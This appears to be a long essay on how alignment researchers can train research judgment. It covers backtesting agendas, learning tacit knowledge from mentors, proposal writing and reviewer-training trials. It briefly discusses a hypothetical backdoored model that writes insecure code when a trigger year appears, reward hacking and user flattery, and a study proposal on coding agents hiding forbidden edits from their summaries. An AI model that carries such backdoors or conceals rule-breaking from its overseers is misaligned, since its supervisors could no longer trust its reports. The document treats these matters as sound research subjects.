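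Sparse autoencoders make a good backtest from the start of 2024 because people with opposite views had already recorded their opinions. One researcher who had proposed the method expected it to be "pretty central" to interpretability for the foreseeable future, but added that the future wasn't very foreseeable. A sceptic in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought the field was very far from useful, although the new results had made them somewhat more hopeful.

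Both were largely right. The method did become central, but Google DeepMind's team gave it a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. Google DeepMind still released a new collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. A learner who had asked only "will sparse autoencoders succeed?" would have had trouble scoring the answer. They would have needed to ask separately how many researchers would use the method and whether it would beat a simple probe.

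### Three meanings of "held up"

People say that an agenda held up if its predictions came true, if other researchers adopted its methods, or if it reduced the risk from AI. An agenda can meet some of these criteria but not others, as happened in all three cases.

| Agenda | Did its predictions come true? | Did people adopt its methods? | Did it reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete problems (2016) | Mostly, especially about reward hacking | Learned rewards everywhere, side-effect penalties hardly at all | Disputed |
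| Debate (2018) | Partly, with an important counterexample | Among researchers, apparently not in main training runs | No evidence yet |
| Sparse autoencoders (from 2022) | Yes for finding readable features, no for beating simple methods on several tasks | Widely | Unclear |

Learned rewards show that a method can be widely adopted without clearly reducing risk. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned in 2016 that an easily measured signal, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?", would not perfectly track what people care about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made one of its models flatter users, and said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The prediction came true in a system that used one of the methods the paper had suggested. Training with learned rewards also made chatbots far more helpful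 and easier to sell, and researchers disagree about whether it has made the world safer.

An agenda's effect on risk is hard to judge because it depends on what would have happened without the agenda. The researcher who expected sparse autoencoders to be central also estimated that their own post had sped up the wider research programme by between 0.1 and 4 months, a fortyfold range even though they were unusually well placed to know. A learner can put a probability on claims like this, but they don't belong in the Brier score because nobody will ever settle them. It's still worth writing a few sentences about an agenda's effect on risk, because that effect should decide which agenda to work on.

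### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work, runs a public version of this exercise. Every winter its users judge posts from an earlier year, which are by then one to two years old. They nominate posts for two weeks, write reviews for a month and vote for two weeks. When the forum announced *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, it asked people which posts had proved valuable and withstood further scrutiny.

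Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can give the top mark to only eleven posts. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, published in February 2026, counts 4,826 posts written in 2024 on all subjects. Users nominated 671 of them. Only 94 people wrote reviews, and 196 posts received at least one review and a positive vote. The forum chose 50 to display.

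A learner can use this archive by reading an old post and writing down a verdict and a few probabilities before reading the reviews. In January 2021, one user made this easier by turning posts from 2019 into 26 claims and letting readers record their confidence in each. The forum has also tried prediction markets on which posts will do well. However, forecasting the vote mostly measures whether the learner understands the forum's taste, much as citations reflect the taste of a field.

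The announcement of the 2024 round, *Are we full of bullshit?*, argues that fields need some way to check whether the ideas that excited them still make sense. It concedes that even when machine learning experiments are easy to repeat, it's often unclear how much they reveal about the questions behind them. One commenter objected that the review doesn't try to falsify anything, and suggested a contest for posts that were popular and wrong. Another replied that you can already find those posts by comparing a post's original popularity with its review result. A post also needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one helps it get there, which creates a perverse incentive.

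Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* includes several reviews that authors wrote of their own posts. Alex Turner wrote that he had spent much of a year thinking about the "pedagogical mistakes" in his 2018 post on measuring an AI system's impact. Another author, who had written a forecast about AI, had become less worried about AI propaganda and noted that AI had mastered the board game Diplomacy sooner than expected. A third still thought their post about the brain was right in spirit but offered to list its errors.

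The most useful of these is about causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing whether an explanation of a neural network's behaviour is correct. According to the reading notes *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the researchers' first explanation of one small network accounted for only 35% of its performance, and a revised one for 86%. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, wrote in his review that the negative results led his organisation, Redwood Research, to abandon interpretability a few months later. He was glad it did, but thought the work had low impact overall because few other people changed their plans.

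Of these reviewers, only he reports dropping a whole line of work. The others mostly admit to errors of explanation, detail or timing and stand by their main idea. They may well be right to, but people whose main idea turned out to be wrong have less reason to write a review.

### Reading the history of science

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah recommends books on the history of science and asks readers to think about why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Steinhardt gives similar advice in *Film Study for Research*. He reads histories to learn about decisions whose consequences take years to appear, because learning about them from his own research would take decades. He likes *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, on nuclear physics, and *The Eighth Day of Creation*, on molecular biology, because they follow individuals closely and include the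 dead ends.

Reading a history tests the reader's judgment only if they stop at each decision and write down what they would do. For example, in 1934 Enrico Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces instead. The reader could stop there and write down how likely she was to be right and which experiment would settle it. Hardly anyone took her seriously until late 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, among the products.

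Most people with an interest in physics know how that ended, so less famous episodes make better practice. The lessons also have to apply in another field. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay pointed out that athletes study film of people playing the same game, whereas alignment researchers seldom find anyone who wants to do quite the same research.

In another exercise, Olah asks researchers how their own taste, or their community's, has been wrong over the past few years. He also asks them to find a neighbouring school with different taste and state its view as strongly as they can. For an interpretability researcher, that view might be the one in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which argues that the field's findings have repeatedly caused excitement but none has held up. The strongest version of this is an argument from base rates, which someone could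 have made in 2023 by listing earlier methods and what became of them. The interpretability researcher can make the same list and see whether they agree with every entry.

### Leaks, survivors and small samples

The worst problem is that learners may already know something about how the research turned out, often without realizing it. Even having heard of a paper is evidence that it did well. Before making any forecasts, learners should write down everything they remember about what came later and drop any questions those memories answer. They can also compare their scores on old agendas with their scores on live forecasts over a similar period. If they do far better on the old agendas, they are probably remembering outcomes.

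Famous agendas are also the ones that survived, so a learner who practises on ten of them will conclude that ambitious papers usually lead to further work. The LessWrong archive can partly correct this, because about 86% of the posts from 2024 received no nomination, and a random draw from any year will produce mostly forgotten ideas. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) is another good source. It assesses whether each proposal's training goal is good, whether training would produce a system that pursues that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones on training cost and performance. The learner can rank all eleven on each point before finding out which ones anyone pursued.

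Even those eleven aren't separate cases, since seven of them rely on some form of AI systems helping people to supervise other AI systems. If that idea fails, they may all fail together. The same goes for several questions about one paper. When each agenda supplies m questions and their outcomes have a correlation of r, the number of independent questions they are worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

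where n is the total. Fourteen agendas with six questions each give 84 questions, about enough to show that someone who is right 65% of the time is beating chance. With a correlation of 0.3, those 84 are worth only 34, and the learner would need about 35 agendas. There may not be 35 well-documented alignment agendas whose fate they don't already know.

Finally, lessons go out of date as models change. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the 2016 list of problems, though it notes that a later survey added monitoring and wider effects on society. The proposed solutions went out of date much faster because they were designed for agents that learn by trial and error in a world of objects. A penalty for side effects that was never used outside gridworlds might be easier to build for a language model that has already learned what a vase is. A learner who concludes that such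 penalties don't work should therefore note which kind of system the evidence came from, and reconsider when researchers stop building that kind.

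## How can a learner study the unspoken judgment of strong researchers?

A backtest needs a research agenda whose outcome the learner doesn't know, and alignment has few of those, but an experienced researcher can give an opinion on almost any research question within minutes. Strong researchers often struggle to explain their decisions, so a learner who only asks for general advice will miss much of what they know. The learner can learn more by predicting what the expert will say, watching them work, or questioning them closely about one past decision. Similar methods have helped people learn in other fields, though in alignment it's harder to check that the expert is right.

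### A laser nobody could build from instructions

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that an expert uses but has trouble stating. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how it spreads among physicists trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were still trying. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

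Some of the missing information was secret because the university laboratories competed with each other. One scientist told Collins that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. Even an open expert, though, couldn't pass on what they didn't know. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and led them to think that very precise machining was needed. A group that tried to follow this advice couldn't. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

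Who passes the knowledge on also matters. *Collins*, a web page about Collins's work, quotes his later finding that no scientist built the laser with help from a "middle man", meaning someone who hadn't built one. A learner who wants to know how people choose research agendas should therefore ask someone who has chosen a few, not only someone who has read a lot about it.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. The alignment examples in the table are invented.

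| Kind | Why papers leave it out | Possible example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Eight prompts that failed before the one in the paper |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | A mentor reads raw model outputs before any statistics and assumes everyone does |
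| Ostensive | It's easier to point at than to describe | What a healthy training curve looks like |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Trying every new method first on a model they know well |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | A feeling that a result is too clean |

Learners can bring out concealed knowledge and mismatched salience by asking better questions. They may be able to pick up uncognised knowledge only through long contact with people who have it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compares learning science to learning a language or culture. Olah suggests that people who lack hands-on knowledge of an area help with someone else's project there, which also lets them watch how that person makes decisions.

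The physicists had a great advantage over alignment researchers because they could see whether a laser worked. Someone who had picked up a useless habit from another laboratory would eventually find out, whereas a learner who picks up a mentor's taste in research agendas may never get such a test.

### Rated ideas and interviews

Olah's exercise with a list of ideas is the simplest way to get many of an expert's opinions quickly. In the version below, the learner also guesses the mentor's ratings, which Olah doesn't ask for.

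1. Write down ten research ideas in a sentence or two each.
2. Rate each one from 1 to 10, then guess the mentor's rating.
3. Ask the mentor to rate them without seeing your numbers.
4. Think about the largest differences on your own for a day.
5. Discuss the ones where you still disagree.

A mentor can get through ten ideas in about an hour, but ten ratings are too few to measure the learner's overall judgment reliably, since a rank correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance. The discussion is more useful, especially if it reveals a fact the learner didn't know. Some mentors rate nearly everything 6 or 7. It helps to ask them which two ideas they would drop first.

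*Research Taste Exercises* also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick their problems, why they work on them, and what their big picture of research is. Olah notes that PhD students often use short meetings with visiting researchers to pitch their own projects, and he suspects they would learn more by asking about research in general. The machine learning researcher Preetum Nakkiran adds that people almost never write their big-picture goals in papers.

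Learners without such visitors can read published interviews. LessWrong's *Research Taste* tag page lists one with Caspar Oesterheld about conceptual research, and a 2024 post with Ethan Perez about how he selects projects. In a live interview, though, the learner can ask follow-up questions. If a researcher says "I look for tractable problems", the learner could ask about a problem that looked tractable but wasn't.

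### Predicting a mentor's advice

Nanda recommends that learners predict a mentor's answer and reasoning before asking a question. If the answer surprises them, they should find out what knowledge or rule of thumb the mentor used that they lacked. He also advises them to repeat the mentor's argument back in their own words and ask what is missing, which he calls one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

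Suppose a learner has fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2027. They train a linear probe to tell from the model's internal activity whether this hidden behaviour is about to appear, and it's right 97% of the time. Before asking the mentor what to do next, they start filling in this record:

| | What the learner writes |
|---|---|
| Predicted advice | Repeat it on a larger model (60%), try a different trigger (25%), write it up (5%), something else (10%) |
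| Predicted reason | Larger models are closer to the systems we worry about |
| Actual advice | Train the same probe on the original model, before any fine-tuning |
| What I missed | I never asked whether a probe could score 97% with no hidden behaviour to find |
| My paraphrase | "The probe may only be reading the year in the prompt, so a larger model would repeat the mistake" |
| Mentor's correction | "Yes, but it's also a twenty-minute test. If it took a week, I'd try a different trigger first" |

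The probe gets 96% on the original model, so it was almost certainly detecting the year. The learner now has a rule to test at later meetings, which is to run any new detector on a model that lacks what it is meant to detect. Without the paraphrase, they might have missed that the mentor also cared about how long the test would take.

A learner should predict the mentor's reason as well as the advice, because they can guess the right answer for the wrong reason and not notice. They should also record whether the advice turned out well. Otherwise a rising score may show only that they have learned to imitate one person. Experienced safety researchers agreed very little about proposals in Baig and colleagues' study, so it would also help to ask a second mentor the same questions.

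### Film study

In *Film Study for Research*, Steinhardt compares researchers to basketball players who hope to keep improving just by playing games, without also watching film of themselves and others as athletes do. Nobody routinely films great researchers, and a paper shows only the finished product, so Steinhardt looks for places where researchers think in public without much preparation.

Steinhardt's favourite source is blogs. The statistician Andrew Gelman often posts his immediate reactions to papers people send him, including which parts convince him and which seem sketchy. Steinhardt became a professor of statistics after taking very few classes in it, and he says he probably learned more from Gelman's blog than from those classes. He recommends a blog's earlier posts (though not the very earliest), because writers become more guarded as their audience grows. He also recommends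 debates where people are trying to make good arguments, and the questions after seminars. For programming, learners can watch people code on live streams or work alongside another student.

A learner who passively reads a blog post about a paper can easily feel that they would have said the same. To practice judgment, they can read the paper first, write down its strongest and weakest points, and then read the blogger's reaction. Steinhardt suggests something similar for proofs and clever experiments. Learners who don't see how they would have come up with an idea can look for a change in how they think that would reliably produce such ideas, and ask other people if they can't find one.

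A commenter objected that academic blogs mostly show people judging or understanding research rather than doing it. Steinhardt replied that judging earlier work is one of the more important skills in research, and more important than programming in most fields. The commenter agreed that this mattered but said that many people who understand a field well can't produce interesting new research in it. Both points seem right. Reading Gelman could teach someone to notice a weak comparison in their own experiment, but it wouldn't give them practice in deciding what to do after three failed attempts.

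Other commenters suggested sources closer to actual research. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has recorded himself solving problems in detail, though he seems to choose fairly accessible ones. A student could also ask to record conversations with their advisor and listen again a month later, when they know more about how the advice worked out.

### Research in public

Public research journals show decisions as well as judgments. In *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, Kwa posted frequent notes on his alignment work in November and December 2023, partly so that others could compare their research process with his. Because he wrote each entry before he knew what would happen next, a reader can stop after an entry, write down what they would do, and then read on to see what Kwa did.

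In the entry for 13 November, Kwa was modifying the neural network of KataGo, a program that plays Go, to choose the worst move instead of the best. Early results looked promising. A learner could stop reading there and decide what to check. Kwa suspected that the network was doing something trivial, so he looked at its moves and found that it always played in one of two corners. He wished he had checked earlier, but he could save the project by allowing only moves further from the edge.

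By 25 November, he had drawn a diagram of how different research directions might lead to useful applications. It convinced him that work on circuit discovery (finding the few connections inside a network that carry out a particular task) was likely to be useful, partly because it might help remove capabilities from a model. On 28 November, he came across a paper that already did more than half of what he eventually wanted from circuit discovery. That day, Buck Shlegeris also suggested that someone who wants to remove capabilities should perhaps optimise for that directly. A reader who had stopped at 25 November could check whether they had raised either issue.

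The entry for 5 December concerns a possible bug in Kwa's code. He was testing it on a small network whose correct circuit, with 11 connections, was already known, and it found a circuit with only two connections that worked almost perfectly. In *leogao's shortform*, an alignment researcher advises treating any shocking result in your own experiment as 80% likely to be a bug. Kwa suspected one too and wrote more and more tests, but the small circuit was correct. His method replaced the values on discarded connections with values from another input. One component gave the same output for every valid input, so replacing its values changed nothing.

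If a researcher's rule is that 80% of surprising results come from bugs, one exception doesn't refute it. Learners can check the rule by counting how many of the last twenty surprising results in their own logs came from bugs.

The journal is useful because it records real choices, including regrettable ones, and soon shows what came of many of them. Kwa was applying to mentoring programmes at the time, so his decisions aren't a model to copy. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) looks back on a year of loosely mentored work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An account like that covers more time, but the person giving it already knows how things turned out.

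Recordings capture decisions too small for a journal. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda (2022) filmed himself investigating whether a tiny transformer could infer the order of its input without position information, and found that it could with two layers. The video includes fifteen minutes of debugging. One group of five people paused it repeatedly to predict what would come next.

Another viewer, Garrett Baker, discovered a flaw in his own research by watching. He had been multiplying matrices and plotting the results without any theory of what the network was doing, so he couldn't learn anything from an interesting plot. Nanda replied that exploring without a hypothesis is also valid, but harder. Baker's only complaint was that when an AI coding assistant filled in some code, Nanda didn't explain why it was what he wanted.

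Nanda warned that he had chosen a small, self-contained question because it would make a good recording, and that he wouldn't have published the video if it had been too messy. Viewers therefore see fewer dead ends than they would if they sat next to him for a week.

### Asking about one particular decision

Psychologists have more systematic ways to study how experts think, such as the think-aloud protocol, in which a person says whatever passes through their mind while working on a task. The listener says "keep talking" if the person falls silent but doesn't ask for explanations. A learner could record themselves thinking aloud for ten minutes about an unfamiliar paper, then ask a mentor to do the same with that paper. The recordings could show that the mentor goes straight to the number of test questions while the learner is still reading the introduction, a habit the mentor might never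 have thought to mention.

Most important research decisions take longer than ten minutes, and many happened years ago. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for uncovering the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work, often through interviews about specific events. In one version, the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed in work with fire commanders, the interviewer goes over a single incident several times:

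1. The expert chooses a difficult decision of their own and tells the story.
2. The two of them draw up a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently.
3. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen, and which options they considered.
4. The interviewer asks what would have changed the decision, and what a beginner would have got wrong.

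A learner can ask a researcher, "When did you first doubt that project, and what were you looking at?" The researcher might recall that the plots improved every week but nobody could say what they would do if the method worked. The learner can then look for that sign in their own projects. Asking "How do you know when to drop a project?" is less useful, because the researcher may say only that they drop projects that stop being promising.

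Militello (2026) describes a simplified set of methods for studying expert judgment, first published in 1998 and meant for people who haven't studied psychology. A recording can also help experts remember what they were thinking. In *Getting inside the expert head* (2018), four doctors who led emergency teams wore eye-tracking glasses while treating ten trauma patients, then answered questions while watching the video recorded from their own point of view. An alignment researcher could do much the same with a screen recording of an afternoon's work.

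Experts leave out a lot when they explain what they do without help. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared ways of getting surgeons to describe an operation on an artery, and found that descriptions produced through cognitive task analysis were about 70% more complete than those from unaided recall. If the cognitive task analysis interviews produced 100 steps, the unaided descriptions contained about 59, so the surgeons left out about 41. People sometimes cite the result incorrectly as showing that surgeons leave out 70% of what a trainee needs.

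*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure to open a patient's airway, then interviewed them about it. When teaching, they had left out about half of the actions and nearly three-quarters of the decisions. The second figure is rough because the procedure had only five decisions, but it makes sense that decisions would be easier to forget. A student watching an operation can't see why the surgeon chose to cut in a particular place.

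Training built on these interviews also seems to work. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations compared with training whose content was chosen in other ways. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. The effect varied considerably with the method and the setting. It might well be smaller for research, because a surgeon repeats much the same steps with the next patient, while a researcher may never face the same choice of project again.

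### Comparing rankings with a panel

Klein's ShadowBox method lets people learn from experts who aren't present. Trainees read a realistic scenario that pauses at several decision points. At each one, they rank the options and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked them and why. Finally, they note what the experts saw that they had missed.

Kwa's entry of 13 November would make a good alignment exercise. A learner reads that the early results look promising and ranks four next steps:

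| Next step | Learner's rank | Panel's rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Repeat it with another version of KataGo | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Look at the moves | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Write up the result | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The differences in this invented example add up to 4. With n options, random rankings differ by (n² − 1)/3 on average, which is 5 for four options, so the learner did only slightly better than chance. The panel's reasons would matter more than the score. If two members wrote that a trivial strategy can produce a good number, the learner would know to check for that next time.

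Three researchers could write the rankings and reasons for ten such cases in an afternoon, and any number of learners could then use them. The researchers should rank the options separately and keep any minority opinion, because an average would hide how much they disagreed.

Klein and Borders reported in 2016 that US service members who practised with ShadowBox matched the experts' rankings more closely than a comparison group did. This is to be expected, because the training shows people how the experts rank things. Whether trainees make better decisions depends on the quality of the expert panel and on whether the trainees learned the experts' reasons or only their preferences.

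### Do good mentors produce good researchers?

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi used records of nearly 40,000 scientists to examine whether a mentor's skill carries over to their students. They compared students of mentors who later won a major prize with students of other mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field.

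Comparing mentors before the prize is clever because the prize couldn't have attracted students who joined then. But the mentors may still have been better at choosing students. Suppose 10% of students are exceptional and have a 10% chance of winning a prize, while the rest have a 1% chance. A mentor with typical students would have 1.9% of them win. A mentor who can spot talent, so that 40% of their students are exceptional, would have 4.6% win, which is 2.4 times the rate even if both mentors teach equally well. Ma and colleagues matched students on what was in the records, so any remaining difference in talent would have to be something mentors could see that wasn't recorded. That seems quite possible, since mentors interview people before taking them on.

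A mentor who later wins a prize can also nominate former students and introduce them to influential colleagues. This would help their careers without improving their judgment.

Ma and colleagues also found that the most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. Selection could partly explain this too, because the most able students may be the first to become independent. Still, the finding fits the idea that students gain more from learning how a mentor thinks than from working on the mentor's problems. It would make sense for someone choosing an alignment mentor to ask former students what they learned to do differently and whether they now work on their own questions.

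### When experts are wrong

Experts may also be wrong about why they made a decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

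In 1980, Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can usually report what they are thinking about while they do a task. If they are asked later why they did something, they may have to guess, especially if they never noticed the real cause, as was probably true of the position of the stockings. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud slowed people down but hardly changed how well they performed, whereas asking them to explain themselves did change their performance.

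This is a good reason to prefer think-aloud recordings and questions about what the expert noticed to general questions about why they succeed. These methods don't fully solve the problem for research taste, since a quick intuition may leave the expert little to report. A learner can treat an expert's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If a mentor claims to choose projects for their tractability, the learner can rate the next ten ideas for tractability and see whether the ratings predict which ones the mentor likes. If the mentor keeps choosing difficult projects with surprising early results, the stated reason is probably incomplete.

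An expert can also report their reasons accurately and still be wrong about the research. Physicists at Glasgow spent years trying to match Russian measurements of how long sapphire crystals vibrate. In 1998 they worked with a Russian expert for a week and came to trust him completely, partly because he could predict which changes to the apparatus would make things worse. He left them a crystal he said was good enough. They tried suspending it 20 ways over three weeks without getting a high reading. He then told them the crystal was worse than he had thought. Collins reports that they went on trusting him. Their trust was justified, because in 1999 they got the result with his help and another crystal. But if he had been wrong, they could have lost more years by trusting him.

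Christian Szegedy's warning about respected mentors applies more strongly to questions that no measurement will ever settle. In the same post, Sergey Gorbunov tells junior researchers not to listen to established ones, because they have their own agendas, and jokes that his advice can be used to overturn itself. Olah replies to Szegedy that it depends on the person. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to plan their own research from the start, while others would thrive. He also warns students against changing their interests to suit an advisor, because the resulting ideas tend to be compromises and give students little chance to develop their own taste.

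A learner can decide whether to defer to a mentor one type of question at a time. When the two disagree, the learner can write down what each of them expects and run the smallest experiment that would show who is right. If the learner is right most of the time about, say, which datasets are too noisy to use, they can stop deferring on that question and keep asking the mentor about others.

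## Does writing proposals and criticising other people's work build judgment?

A learner and a mentor need something specific, such as a written proposal, to find out where they disagree. A learner can write twenty proposals in the time it takes to carry out one. Criticising other people's papers and proposals exercises some of the same judgments. Nobody seems to have tested whether either practice makes researchers choose better problems. The nearest evidence comes from trials of training for journal reviewers, which found small gains or none, and from classroom experiments on writing.

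### What to commit to

*Research Taste Exercises* recommends that researchers write a few pages and ask for feedback before spending more than a month on anything. The pages should explain why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what the researcher expects to find, with some initial evidence.

Research funders use a longer list. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions to help its officials evaluate proposed programmes. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still uses them to assess every proposed programme. ARPA-H (2024), its counterpart for health research, has adopted them too. Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist* lists all eight. The table matches some of them to five things a learner should write down in a training proposal.

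| The learner writes | Nakkiran's version | Heilmeier's nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Why it is interesting | What are you trying to do, in words without jargon? |
| Why the answer matters | Why it will be valuable | Who cares, and what difference would success make? |
| The expected finding, with a probability | What you expect, with initial evidence | What is new, and why do you think it will work? |
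| The cheapest test that could sink the project | – | What are the risks, and what are the mid-term and final "exams"? |
| What to do after each possible result | – | – |

Heilmeier also asked how the work is done today, what the limits of current practice are, how much the project will cost and how long it will take. He was dealing with people who wanted funding, so he asked what would happen if they succeeded. A learner should also write down what happens if the project fails. If the project has a 30% chance of working and a negative result would interest nobody, the learner has a 70% chance of getting nothing useful from it.

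The proposal can be short. Baig and colleagues started from 93 fellowship proposals by full-time researchers, which averaged about 700 words for a four-month project. A two-week sprint needs only a paragraph or two.

Olah's post also includes two quick checks from other researchers. Rachel Prudden imagines that another group has published the paper she has in mind and asks whether she would be excited to read it. Boaz Barak looks for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if the result won't sound impressive. Writing a proposal also delays the start of the project by a day or two, which may be useful. Andy Matuschak says he tends to rush into an idea as soon as it seems feasible, although he can often find a deeper version by waiting.

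### A proposal about agents' summaries

Suppose a learner is interested in AI coding agents, which are language models that work on software by themselves and then summarise what they did. Busy supervisors may read only the summary. The learner writes this draft:

> We will study whether AI agents are honest about their work, which is essential for safety. We will build a benchmark of 1,000 programming tasks and measure how honestly ten models describe their actions. We expect to find that models are sometimes dishonest. This will help developers build more honest agents.

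A colleague criticises each part, and the learner revises it.

| Part | Criticism | Revision | Judgment exercised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A summary may leave out a forbidden action just because it is short | Do agents leave out an edit to a file more often when they were told not to touch that file? | Separating two explanations |
| Why it matters | Who would do anything differently? | If they do, supervisors who read only summaries will miss rule-breaking in particular | Choosing a problem |
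| Expected finding | "Sometimes" can't be wrong | Summaries mention 70% of permitted edits and 40% of forbidden ones, with a 60% chance that the gap is at least 20 points | Forecasting |
| Cheapest test | Building the benchmark takes ten weeks and comes first | Run 20 tasks that are easier with the forbidden edit, and count how often the agent makes it | Doing the riskiest part first |
| After each result | The plan is the same whatever happens | Three different next steps (below) | Interpreting results |

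The quickest test is to check whether the agent breaks the rule at all, and it comes before any measurement of honesty because an agent that never breaks the rule has nothing to hide. The learner needs about 42 summaries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 40%. If the agent never breaks the rule in the 20 runs, it probably does so less than 14% of the time, and at that rate collecting 42 forbidden edits would take more than 300 runs. The learner would then look for a more tempting task or drop the idea, after an afternoon of work instead of ten weeks.

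If the agent does break the rule often enough, the learner commits to one of these next steps:

- If summaries leave out forbidden edits much more often, find out whether the agent admits to them when asked directly.
- If summaries leave out many edits of both kinds, try giving the agent a form to fill in.
- If summaries mention nearly all edits of both kinds, write a page about it and move on.

The revised proposal is much easier to test, but a second colleague might find a worse problem with it. Programmers use software that records every change to a file, so a supervisor can find forbidden edits without reading the summary. It would be better to study violations that leave no such record, like making up a figure the agent was supposed to look up.

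Most of the first colleague's comments were about tactical judgment, and the learner could address them by being more precise. The second colleague's comment was about whether anyone needs the answer. A learner who hears only the first kind may become good at designing clean experiments on questions that don't matter, so it makes sense to ask at least one reader to ignore the methods and criticise only the choice of question.

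### How to criticise a paper for practice

1. Read the paper, skipping its section on limitations, and state its central claim in one sentence.
2. List at least two other explanations for the main result.
3. Describe an experiment that would separate them, and say what each explanation predicts.
4. Compare your notes with the published reviews, if there are any, and with later work.

A good paper to start with is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues. They turned yes-or-no questions into pairs of contradictory statements and trained a probe on a language model's internal activity so that the probabilities it gave the two statements in each pair added up to about 1. They trained the probe without labels for which statements were true, but it often gave the true one the higher probability. Their central claim is that this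 method can find a model's knowledge without relying on its outputs.

A learner might suspect that the probe had found something else that differs between a statement and its opposite, such as the beliefs of a person mentioned in the text. To test this, they could add an invented character's opinion, chosen at random, to every prompt. A probe that detects the model's knowledge should be unaffected by that opinion. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2023 and found that the method often detected the character's opinion instead.

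Later work is a better check on a learner's criticisms than reviews are. Reviewers often disagree and also miss things, so a learner may be right about a point that none of them mentioned. But researchers mostly write follow-ups to prominent papers, and a follow-up is more interesting if it finds a flaw. Someone who practises only on papers that later work found flawed will come to expect a fatal flaw in every paper, so they should include some whose results other groups have confirmed.

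### Trials of training for reviewers

The best-known trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), randomly assigned reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three manuscripts, which the reviewers assessed over the following months.

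Trained reviewers found about three of the nine major errors, compared with about two for the control group. Reviews by the self-taught group also scored 0.29 points higher on a five-point quality scale, but the researchers had decided that a difference below 0.4 wouldn't matter to an editor. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the benefits had disappeared six months later.

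Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed the same kind of data from 607 reviewers, who caught on average fewer than three of the nine major errors before any training. They already reviewed for a leading journal, so experience alone hadn't made them thorough.

Other trials have been no more encouraging. A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers (including the one at the *BMJ*) and found no effect of training on the quality of reviews. But the trials had quite different results and tested different things, from workshops to sending reviewers the editor's rating of their review. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, searched for randomised trials up to April 2022 and concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement, and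 that it was unclear whether the trials had measured quality properly.

Most of this training was brief, but longer contact with a mentor didn't clearly help either. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) reports a trial in which *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly assigned its new reviewers over four years to receive either written materials alone or the same materials and a discussion of each of their first three reviews with an experienced reviewer. The mentored reviewers' later reviews were no better. Reviewers without a mentor could still see the other reviews of a paper after the editor's decision, so the trial doesn't show whether comparing one's own review with other people's helps.

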